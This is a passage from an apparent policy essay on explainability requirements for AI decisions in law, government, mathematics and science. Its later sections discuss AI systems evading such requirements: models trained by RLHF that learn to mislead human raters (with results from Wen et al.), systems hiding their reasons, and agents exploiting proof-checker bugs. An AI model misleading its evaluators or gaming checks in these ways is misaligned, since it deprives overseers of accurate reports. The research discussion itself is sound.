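3. It can also show people the data it holds about them and check that the algorithm processed those data as intended.
4. American courts usually defer to agencies on technical questions.

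Conclusion: a responsible agency can meet its legal duties even if nobody can say intuitively why the algorithm produced a particular output.

The first premise is right, and the argument works well for decisions such as which factories to inspect first, where the agency mainly has to show that its method finds violations. The Houston district could not have shown even that its method worked, because it never checked its scores.

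The argument is weaker when the output itself determines what someone is entitled to. A claimant who missed an appointment wants to know why the office thought their excuse was unreasonable. If the office answers that its model agrees with experienced officials 96% of the time, the claimant still doesn't know what was wrong with the excuse, and an appeal judge could not review that answer for legal error.

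Martin Murillo, an engineer and political scientist, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Machine Learning Could Make Government More Incomprehensible* that publishing an algorithm's code and data will only add to the confusion if the law it applies is already so convoluted that only a few well-informed groups can follow it. Those groups may also be the ones best able to exploit the algorithm. His worry is close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, but he thinks machine learning could help if governments used it to make laws clearer.

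Busuioc and colleagues object to relying on explanations at all, because whoever writes the explanation controls what outsiders learn. They want agencies to disclose documents and data in as raw a form as possible. Most citizens could not make sense of these, but journalists, lawyers and academics could examine them on the public's behalf. Busuioc and colleagues accept that disclosure alone doesn't hold anyone to account. Disclosure would have helped in Houston and the Netherlands, where outsiders needed the scores and the risk factors. In Australia it would have helped less than a tribunal whose rulings the government had to follow.

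### Risk scores at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis*, American courts had to decide what defendants may know about a risk score. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The report prepared for his sentencing included high-risk scores from COMPAS, the proprietary tool that Rudin compares with a three-rule model. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

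Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company would not disclose how it calculated them. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. He could check the questionnaire answers and public records that the scores were based on, and the trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

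The Wisconsin court did limit how the scores can be used. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the scores. Reports must also include warnings that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool treats minorities.

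These limits give a defendant less protection than the Houston ruling offered teachers. Loomis could have discovered that a clerk had entered someone else's conviction as his, but not whether the tool gave his age too much weight. The warning doesn't help the judge much either, because it gives general reasons to distrust the score without showing whether it is wrong in a particular case. The experiments on overreliance suggest that judges might still give the score some weight while believing that their independent reasons determined the sentence.

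### Judgments drafted with AI

A language model can draft the reasons for a decision as well as suggest the result. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including false quotations. In October they told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT for one ruling and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other, and that both drafts had been released before the usual checks.

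Other judges have used AI more openly. In 2023 a Colombian judge, Juan Manuel Padilla, quoted ChatGPT's answers in a ruling on an autistic child's medical costs. Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2024 that this had not made the proceedings unfair, because he had used the tool only after reaching his decision. It also held that AI must never replace a judge's reasoning. In 2025 a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used AI to summarize documents for a procedural ruling. He said he had checked the summaries, had not used AI for legal research and had made the decision himself.

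A judge has to be able to vouch for the reasons in a judgment because the losing party and the appeal court will treat them as the grounds for the decision. If a model wrote them and the judge merely found them convincing, the appeal court would be reviewing an argument that nobody had used to decide the case. In a simple case the result would probably be the same, but the parties were entitled to have a judge consider their arguments, and legally sound reasons aren't evidence that the judge did.

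Courts faced a similar problem before language models. In *Cojocaru* (2013), Canada's Supreme Court considered a medical negligence judgment in which the trial judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs almost word for word from one side's submissions. The court held that copying alone didn't invalidate the judgment. The test was whether a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not thought about the issues independently, and this judge had rejected some of that side's arguments.

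Courts could sensibly ask the same question about an AI draft, but evidence would be harder to find. In *Cojocaru*, the other side had seen the submissions and had a chance to answer them, whereas neither side sees an AI system's draft before the ruling. A court could require judges to record their conclusion and main reasons before asking for a draft, and to keep both versions. An appeal court could then see whether the judge had changed their mind and why.

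Many American judges already sign opinions that their clerks drafted, so it would be inconsistent to insist that judges write every word. However, a judge can ask a clerk why a paragraph is there, and a clerk who has read the case can usually answer. A language model will also give a reason, but it may not be the real one, so the judge has to spend time checking the paragraph against the evidence and the law.

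### Human review and its cost

English law now treats decisions differently depending on whether a person is meaningfully involved. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has given people the right to receive information about significant automated decisions that use their personal data, comment on them, obtain human intervention and contest the result. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that these safeguards don't apply if an official was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. Human review can therefore either protect claimants or exclude them from these safeguards. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local councils, identifies the same two roles.

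Huq thinks officials' older duty to inform themselves before deciding could fill part of this gap. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, a minister ordered a local council to carry out plans to replace its grammar schools. He thought the council could not select grammar school pupils in time because teachers were refusing to help, but he had not found out whether it could manage without them. The country's highest court held that he had failed to take reasonable steps to inform himself. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should likewise have to ask whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case.

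This duty would be useful but modest, because courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig has suggested a stricter standard where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt, because an authority that relies more on a system needs to know more about it. Under either standard, the official needs evidence that the system works rather than an explanation of each output. An authority that had read a competent test report might therefore satisfy the court without being able to tell a claimant anything about their own case.

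In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found British protections inadequate. The committee describes the law as patchy and confused, and warns that people often don't know that AI has affected them. It calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, organizations that use AI in ways that significantly affect people would have to disclose this and give a "full and comprehensible explanation" of what they use it for. Explaining a system's purpose would not, by itself, tell anyone why it had produced a particular result.

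The committee also says that having a "human in the loop" doesn't by itself make human involvement meaningful. It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that they need permission, practical power and enough time to act on that view. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 human oversight policies. Green argued that such policies often depend on oversight that people can't reliably provide, and may give false reassurance about flawed systems.

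Time is the easiest of these conditions to measure. If a benefits office receives 10,000 AI recommendations a week and officials spend 15 minutes on each, the work takes 2,500 hours, or about 67 full-time staff. At two minutes each, nine people can do it, but they will have little chance of finding an error in a complicated file. The office could instead let the system approve claims by itself and have officials examine only the proposed refusals. If 20% of the recommendations were refusals, spending 15 minutes on each would take 13 or 14 staff. This seems a better use of officials' time than glancing at every file, although someone would still have to check a sample of the approvals for fraud and error.

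Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that AI won't make legal outcomes much cheaper by default, partly because judges need time to decide cases and people need time to understand what they sign. Cheaper drafting could make matters worse by increasing the number of cases. They cite the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel's very rough estimate that AI will increase the volume of litigation two to five times.

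Suppose a court hears 1,000 cases a year, and a judge spends two hours reading and deciding each case and one hour writing the judgment:

Today: 1,000 × (2 + 1) = 3,000 hours

AI does all the writing: 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 hours

AI does all the writing and cases double: 2,000 × 2 = 4,000 hours

Cases increase fivefold: 5,000 × 2 = 10,000 hours

AI summaries could reduce how much judges have to read, but checking them properly takes up some of the time saved, and a judge who doesn't do so may not know the case. Filings may also become longer, since each side can use AI to produce more arguments that the other side has to answer.

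American debt cases show what can happen when courts can't keep up. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit. They also report that some courts have handed cases to assistants or operate without a judge in the room. Hiring more judges would help, but it is expensive. Arbel calculates that spending all of America's civil legal aid money on the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30%, though they would probably need to double it.

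Curl and colleagues also discuss letting the parties choose AI arbitration, which could give someone with a small dispute a ruling in days rather than years and leave judges more time for serious cases. They stress that both sides would have to choose it freely. This would be hard to ensure in debt cases, because a lender could put the choice in the small print of the loan, and most defendants never respond to the claim.

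## Mathematics and science as a test case

One reason to ask a bank or benefits office to explain a decision is that people often can't otherwise tell whether it was right. In mathematics, a formal proof can establish that a result is true even if nobody understands why, so mathematicians can ask what understanding is worth by itself. This question became urgent in 2026 because AI systems produced so many results that nobody understood.

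### How Lean checks a proof

A proof written for Lean, the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, spells out every step. Each step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule or by a theorem already in Lean's library. A proof that two even numbers always add up to an even number might go like this:

1. Let a = 2m and b = 2n, where m and n are whole numbers.
2. Then a + b = 2m + 2n.
3. By the distributive law, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
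4. So a + b is twice a whole number, which is what "even" means.

A person reads this proof for the idea, but Lean only compares symbols. It accepts the third line because it matches the distributive law, and would reject the proof if that line ended in 2(m + 2n).

Nobody has to trust the writer of a Lean proof. As Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026), every proof has to pass a small program called the kernel, which should reject a false step whether a professor or a dishonest AI system wrote it. Some researchers therefore want untrusted AI systems to supply such proofs with their outputs.

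But the kernel can have bugs, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof its user wanted, although Breitner has not seen one try this unless asked to. Mathematicians therefore also run important proofs through independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

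*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks on Alpöge's proof. All 175,187 files compiled without errors. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so they contained no extra assumptions. One independent checker went through the entire proof, which would take a person years to read, in under 28 minutes.

### What still needs a human reader

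Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its writer meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone writing this in Lean can easily forget the word "positive". The statement is then false, because in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

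Someone would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone required a, b and c to be prime, the statement would take only a few lines to prove, and Lean would rightly accept the proof. Only a reader who knew the intended theorem would notice that it was still unproved.

Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem famous for the length of its proof. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest ones. He thinks the fact that Axiom's system could prove the statement is by far the strongest evidence that it is right. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't make the theorem false, but weaker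 evidence that they don't make it too easy to prove.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because mathematicians had already written a formal statement of it for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. According to the Lean community blog, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. People therefore had to check only a short statement and the definitions behind it, not the 17 million lines.

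The same difficulty would arise if governments relied on formal proofs. Yang (2026), in *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, imagines an AI system that plans public services for several districts and supplies a formal proof that no permitted plan costs less. Residents of some districts object that they would have to wait far too long. The proof doesn't resolve their objection, because it assumes requirements that they want to change. Yang suggests turning their complaint into a new requirement, such as a maximum waiting time, and checking whether any plan can meet it and at what cost.

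### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had begun to organize before most of the year's big results. In autumn 2025, about 60 researchers and policymakers met in Leiden, the Netherlands, to discuss how technology would affect mathematics. Participants then spent months drafting the 11-page *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which came out at the start of June 2026.

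Sloman (2026) reports in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that the mathematicians were worried because journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet, and the errors in such proofs can be subtle. They were also concerned that companies kept important details private. For example, Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof model had solved three hard competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

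The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* asks researchers to disclose their use of AI, calls for peer review of all papers, and proposes public funding and legal help so that universities can keep up with companies. The London Mathematical Society's summary adds that researchers should take responsibility for the correctness of their results.

Thousands of mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration, according to Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, though the article finds little consensus on the deeper questions. One critic, profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, thinks that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values, and that mathematicians should focus on new ways to recognize people's work and evaluate machine-generated results. That criticism is fair for rules about credit but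 less so for those about disclosure and responsibility, which also protect readers who cannot check a proof themselves.

### The September recommendations

Formal proofs became much faster to produce over the summer of 2026. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

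OpenAI then announced that it had many new results but gave no details. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, and more than 600 replied. The group used their answers to write *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, dated 29 September 2026. It begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. It also says what the companies should do with the results if they don't stop.

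If a mathematician fully understands a result, AGMAI recommends the traditional route, in which that person posts a preprint, submits the paper to a journal and gives talks about it. If nobody understands the result, the company has to do more. When it releases the result, it should:

1. search the literature and cite whoever first introduced the ideas, even if its model found them independently;
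2. have a model write up the proof like an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements;
3. put the paper in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls and that records later changes;
4. publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost;
5. formalize the proof as far as possible, or say clearly which parts remain informal;
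6. explain how it came to use AI on this problem and, if it releases many results together, how it chose the problems and how many similar ones its models failed to solve.

AGMAI accepts that current models may not write well enough to meet the usual standard for papers, but says companies must still do their best.

The company should then help pay for people to understand the result, and pay more if the result is important or complicated. AGMAI doesn't want the company to direct this work, so existing non-profit institutions would distribute the money. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) mentions grants and conferences as possible uses.

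AGMAI's approach differs from most of the legal rules on AI outputs. The French rule on government algorithms, for example, forbids an agency to rely solely on a system it cannot explain. AGMAI would let a company publish a result that nobody understands, as long as it then helps to pay for efforts to understand it. This works for mathematics because a correct theorem rarely harms anyone in the meantime, but a family that has lost its benefits cannot wait several years to learn why.

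### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, a week after these recommendations, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. They came from a model the company had not made public, and mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI maths release*.

The release followed some of AGMAI's recommendations better than others. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answered one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time, which helps readers judge how impressive the results are. But OpenAI published the manuscripts in its own collection on GitHub, a code-sharing site, rather than in an independent scholarly repository.

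Formalization was incomplete too. Xena counts 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One such paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a smaller result from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered these main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume it did. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none had Lean code.

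Understanding such a large release would take far longer than producing it. OpenAI says its models worked for an average of three hours on each result. If a specialist needed only a week to understand each manuscript, all 722 would take one person about 15 years.

OpenAI changed its approach on 26 October, when it announced three more discoveries, in mathematics, computer science and physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into scientific understanding. OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to study the new results. The experts advised a different release strategy for each field.

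This was an improvement, and the phrase "raw research data" amounts to conceding much of what AGMAI had argued. However, OpenAI approached the experts itself, while AGMAI wanted the community to lead and independent institutions to decide which efforts receive support. Experts the company picks may do excellent work, but they are likely to study whatever it chooses to release.

### Seventeen million lines

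Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, after about six weeks of work with Claude, according to the Chinese news report *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (DeepTech, 2026). A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would solve the problem together in about 2050.

By AGMAI's standards, the release was excellent on formalization and poor on readability. Alpöge published only Lean code, with no paper in English, and Williams thinks it is probably longer than all the Lean code that people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Landymore reports that Alpöge first justified not writing a paper by saying it would be more than 250,000 pages of unreadable "slop" (*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He later said the figure was a joke, the real length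 was about 60,000 pages, and most of the proof was probably unnecessary.

The length of a proof's code is a poor guide to how hard the theorem is to understand. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that a proof's comprehensibility depends in large part on its size once all the familiar ideas are in a shared library. An AI can make a proof much longer by repeating the same argument a hundred times instead of naming it once and referring back to it. In an example from Hales, AI wrote about 500,000 lines on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and later pruning cut them to about 200,000. Software can help shorten proofs, so AI companies could reasonably do more of this before release. But a short proof can still be baffling, so someone has to read it to check that it is understandable.

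### Whether an unread proof is enough

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, writing with Alan Perlis, gave the classic argument against relying on machine-checked proofs in 1979. They were criticizing plans to prove that computer programs work correctly, but they based their case on how mathematicians come to believe theorems:

1. Mathematicians often publish proofs with errors in them, so a published proof doesn't settle the matter by itself.
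2. They gain confidence in a theorem because others read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use its ideas elsewhere.
3. Formal proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody will do this.

Conclusion: such proofs cannot earn the same confidence.

The third premise has held up, since nobody has read the Riemann proof from end to end. But the conclusion doesn't follow for Lean, because mathematicians can share the work of checking a proof without reading it. Experts had vetted the statement, dozens of people compiled the code on their own computers, and others ran checkers they had written separately. This was also a social process, and within about a day it justified more confidence than human referees usually can. But it could not spread the proof's ideas to other problems, as the social process DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis describe does.

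De Toffoli and Duede think a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a mathematician can check the whole argument alone. If nobody can follow a formal proof, mathematicians have to trust the proof-checking programs and the people who ran them.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, takes a similar view in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this an appeal to authority because he hasn't convinced himself that they are true. He compares ordinary proof to a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a sceptic who keeps objecting. Lean can fill the sceptic's role, but a person who reads only the result learns nothing from the objections.

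These are good reasons to want an intelligible proof, but weaker reasons to withhold the word "proof" from a formal one. Mathematicians already take most theorems outside their own specialities on trust, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. And a true result can be useful to people who don't understand it. In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula for counting the primes below x is never wrong by more than

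√x × ln x / (8π)

for any x above 2,657. At x = 10⁴⁰, the formula gives about 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes, and the limit on the error is about 3.7 × 10²⁰, which is less than one part in 10¹⁷. Since November, anyone can rely on this limit without the word "if" and without having read a line of Alpöge's code.

Many mathematicians accept checked results and look for understanding afterwards. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) says that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable. But if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years and he still couldn't see what made the answer true, he would consider the work unfinished. A huge proof that works case by case might need replacing with an argument that shows why all the cases turn out the same way.

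Hales gives more weight to reliability, which in his view makes mathematics useful to science and civilization. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but should not keep problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working.

Others doubt that faster is better for mathematics. Duminil-Copin (2026), in *Care for a little more AI?*, admits that the best models are far better than he is at many mathematical tasks, and welcomes AI solutions to problems with urgent applications. But he questions whether the rest of mathematics needs a rapid spread of AI proofs. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated formalization effort, but warn that formalizing everything as quickly as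 possible would probably do lasting damage.

In late October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and agreed on a middle position. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the building of formal libraries.

Accepting a formally proved theorem now and asking for an understandable proof later seems the best policy for mathematics. Mathematicians can use the theorem in the meantime, and a formal proof doesn't prevent anyone from finding a clearer one. The policy's main weakness is that people may never come to understand why the theorem is true.

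### Fifty years of the four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short proof that people could read. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years until Percy Heawood found a mistake, which shows that people can understand an argument and be convinced by it even when it is wrong.

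Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. Their proof then had two parts:

1. The map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of regions.
2. If a map contains one of these arrangements, a smaller map also needs five colours.

There is therefore no smallest map that needs five colours, and so no such map at all. Anyone can follow this outline, but the second part of the proof took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, and nobody could check all of it by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the result meant changing what mathematicians mean by a proof, because they would be relying on something like an experiment.

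Most mathematicians eventually accepted the four colour theorem, and later work made it more secure. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut the number of arrangements to 633, still using a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a formal proof. But nobody has found a proof that people can check without a computer, or one that makes it obvious why four colours are enough.

This history supports using a result before anyone fully understands it. It also suggests that reliability may improve much faster than understanding. Mathematicians started in a better position in 1976, because Appel and Haken understood their strategy, could explain it, and left only the individual cases to the computer. With the Riemann proof, people also have to recover the strategy from the code.

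AI may make this recovery much faster than it would have been in 1976. Within two weeks of the announcement, mathematicians had written a guide and a short derivation, though both are still incomplete. If models become as good at explaining proofs as they are at finding them, recovery could take months rather than decades. So far, Idrissi has not found them good at explaining proofs. In his experience, they spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the main point only in passing.

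### Who would do the understanding

AGMAI's plan needs people willing to spend years studying proofs they didn't discover. Many of them would be young, and an October survey suggests that young mathematicians are losing confidence in the career. DeepTech reports that three MIT graduate students planned it as a small questionnaire for their own department, but it spread to nearly 60 universities and drew 268 anonymous replies from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

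*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reproduces the central question from a survey of young mathematicians, which was whether their likelihood of staying in academic mathematics had changed. Nearly 70% said it had fallen. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic post.

More than half of the respondents who used AI for research said they didn't like doing so, but over 60% paid for subscriptions themselves. About 17% of all respondents, or roughly 46 people, spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

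People worried about AI may have been more likely to share and answer the questionnaire, so the 70% figure could be too high for young mathematicians in general. Those who said they were less likely to stay may also not leave. On the other hand, the respondents answered before the Riemann proof, which is unlikely to have reassured them.

The survey shows a practical problem with requiring a community to understand AI outputs. Mathematics departments have mostly hired people for proving new theorems, and AI can now do that within hours. Someone who spends two years making sense of an AI proof may publish only one expository paper from it and fail to get a job.

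Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that departments judge candidates more by talks, discussions and oral examinations than by their papers alone. This would both reward and test understanding, because answering an expert's questions for an hour about a proof one doesn't understand is much harder than putting one's name on it. The Harvard summit also called for academic incentives to change. Oral examinations take a lot of staff time, but rewarding written explanations alone would mostly reward people with access to a good language model.

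### Prediction without a proof checker

Empirical scientists cannot separate truth from understanding as mathematicians can, because no program can certify that a theory or prediction is correct. The difference is clear in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that the infinitely many non-trivial zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. Before 2026, computers had checked more than 10 trillion of these zeros and found no exception. In biology that would be overwhelming evidence, but mathematicians still considered the hypothesis unproved. Testing covers only cases like the ones tested, so it cannot replace a formal proof, which covers every case, including those nobody will ever examine.

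AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, is probably the best-known example of useful but opaque prediction in science. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the molecules in the chain, using a neural network trained on known protein shapes.

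The second version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, became famous in 2020 through a blind contest. The organizers chose proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out but not yet published, and AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. By 2022 its developers had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 two of them shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Yet AlphaFold does not explain how a protein chain physically folds.

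Biologists manage without that account because they can often test a prediction, and because AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a structure. But in 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with laboratory data and found that even some with very high confidence scores were wrong in places. They recommended treating the predictions as valuable hypotheses.

The lack of understanding matters more when scientists move away from familiar cases. In 2022 Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters gave AlphaFold a few proteins with single mutations known to disrupt their structure, and it predicted much the same shapes as for the normal versions. A biologist who understood why a protein folds as it does might have expected the mutation to change its shape. AlphaFold had learned mostly from proteins that fold properly, and its excellent results on those did not reveal this weakness.

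If a method passes n independent tests without a failure, researchers can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/n, or 0.3% after 1,000 tests. This limit applies only if future cases resemble the tested ones, and deciding whether they do usually takes some understanding of the subject. In empirical science, understanding is therefore part of the evidence that a prediction will hold in new situations, as well as a separate aim.

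### What drug regulators and journals require

Regulators have long approved drugs that nobody fully understands. Since 1962, American law has required companies to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug works, but they don't have to know how. The Food and Drug Administration requires companies to summarize for doctors what is known about the mechanism, or to say that it is unknown. If an AI system proposed a molecule for reasons that no chemist could follow, the molecule would have to pass the same trials as any other.

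The FDA looks more closely when an AI output is part of the evidence. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asks companies to define exactly what they will use the model for and to provide more evidence when its output has more influence and a mistake would do more harm. Suppose a company uses a model to decide which trial volunteers can go home after taking a drug that occasionally has life-threatening side effects. A volunteer wrongly sent home could die, so the company would need strong evidence that the model works on patients like these. The FDA recognizes that opaque methods make this harder to establish, but it doesn't rule them out.

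Journals mostly require authors to take responsibility for their work and to give others enough information to check it. *Nature* and the leading medical journals don't accept an AI system as an author, because it cannot be accountable for a paper. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for studies of medical prediction models, includes where the data came from, how researchers built the model and how well it performed. A paper can meet these standards even if nobody can explain why the model's predictions are right.

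The dispute over AlphaFold 3 shows that the opacity scientists object to most is secrecy about a system's code. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code, although its policy normally requires authors to make code available. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and the developers released the code for non-commercial use that November. The critics complained that they couldn't test the system properly or build on it, an objection that would also apply to a simple formula if its owner kept it secret.

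AGMAI goes further than this and calls for companies to help pay for understanding as well as provide the means of checking. Neither *Nature* nor the FDA expects the developer of a successful but opaque predictor to fund research into why it works. The case for such a rule is arguably stronger in biology than in mathematics, because a prediction about a new protein might be wrong, whereas a formally proved theorem holds in every case it covers.

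## Whether capable systems would evade the requirement

As AI systems become more capable, their explanations may become more convincing without becoming any truer. A law could then require understandable outputs and get only documents that look like explanations. People who worry about this have at least four different things in mind:

1. Institutions will comply on paper, because real compliance costs them something.
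2. Developers will train models on people's approval, so the models will learn to convince rather than inform.
3. A system with aims of its own will hide its reasons.
4. Nobody will lie, but the true account will be too long to give, and the system will choose what to leave out.

Only the third needs an AI system that deceives anyone on purpose.

### Compliance on paper

Kulveit and colleagues expect that companies may hand authority to AI systems whatever the letter or spirit of the law, if enough money is at stake. Their warning that costly limits on AI invite evasion is about measures such as compulsory human oversight, not their own proposal that AI outputs be understandable, but the reasoning carries over. An institution that cares only about money will evade a rule if

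money saved by evading > chance of getting caught × penalty

Suppose the bank would earn €100,000 a year more with its neural network than with its points formula, and the penalty for sending customers empty explanations is €300,000, as it was for the bank in Berlin. The bank would then profit from evasion unless its chance of getting caught in a given year were above one in three. If the network earned the bank only €3,000 more a year, any chance above 1% would be enough to deter it.

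In most lending and benefits work, simple models predict almost as well as complex ones, so the incentive to evade the requirement should be weak. It may grow in other fields. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who thinks machine learning succeeds by finding whatever works, whether or not people can understand it. He doubts it could have had the same successes if its methods had to be understandable. If he is right, the value lost to a strict requirement will rise with each generation of models, and so will the reward for evading it.

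Capable AI also makes a company that evades the requirement less likely to be caught, unless the regulator does more than read its explanations. The Austrian credit agency's remark about "equal weighting" was obviously useless, which helped CK to challenge it. A language model can now write every refused customer a specific, courteous and well-organized letter for almost nothing, and a regulator who reads a sample of these letters may find nothing wrong with them.

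Kulveit and colleagues add that countries which give up the economic benefits of AI may lose ground to countries that don't. They conclude that limits on AI influence will mostly be stopgaps, though perhaps important ones, and that their success depends on international coordination. This competition is a serious problem for a rule that slows down a whole economy or an army, but a much smaller one for a rule about letters refusing loans, since no country will fall behind because its banks use points formulas.

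This seems the most likely of the four worries to come true, because it requires no change in AI systems or in how institutions behave. Some companies already send empty explanations, though the evidence so far doesn't show how many.

### Training on approval

Developers usually train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to raise the predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the training rewards those answers.

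Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
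|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted human judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

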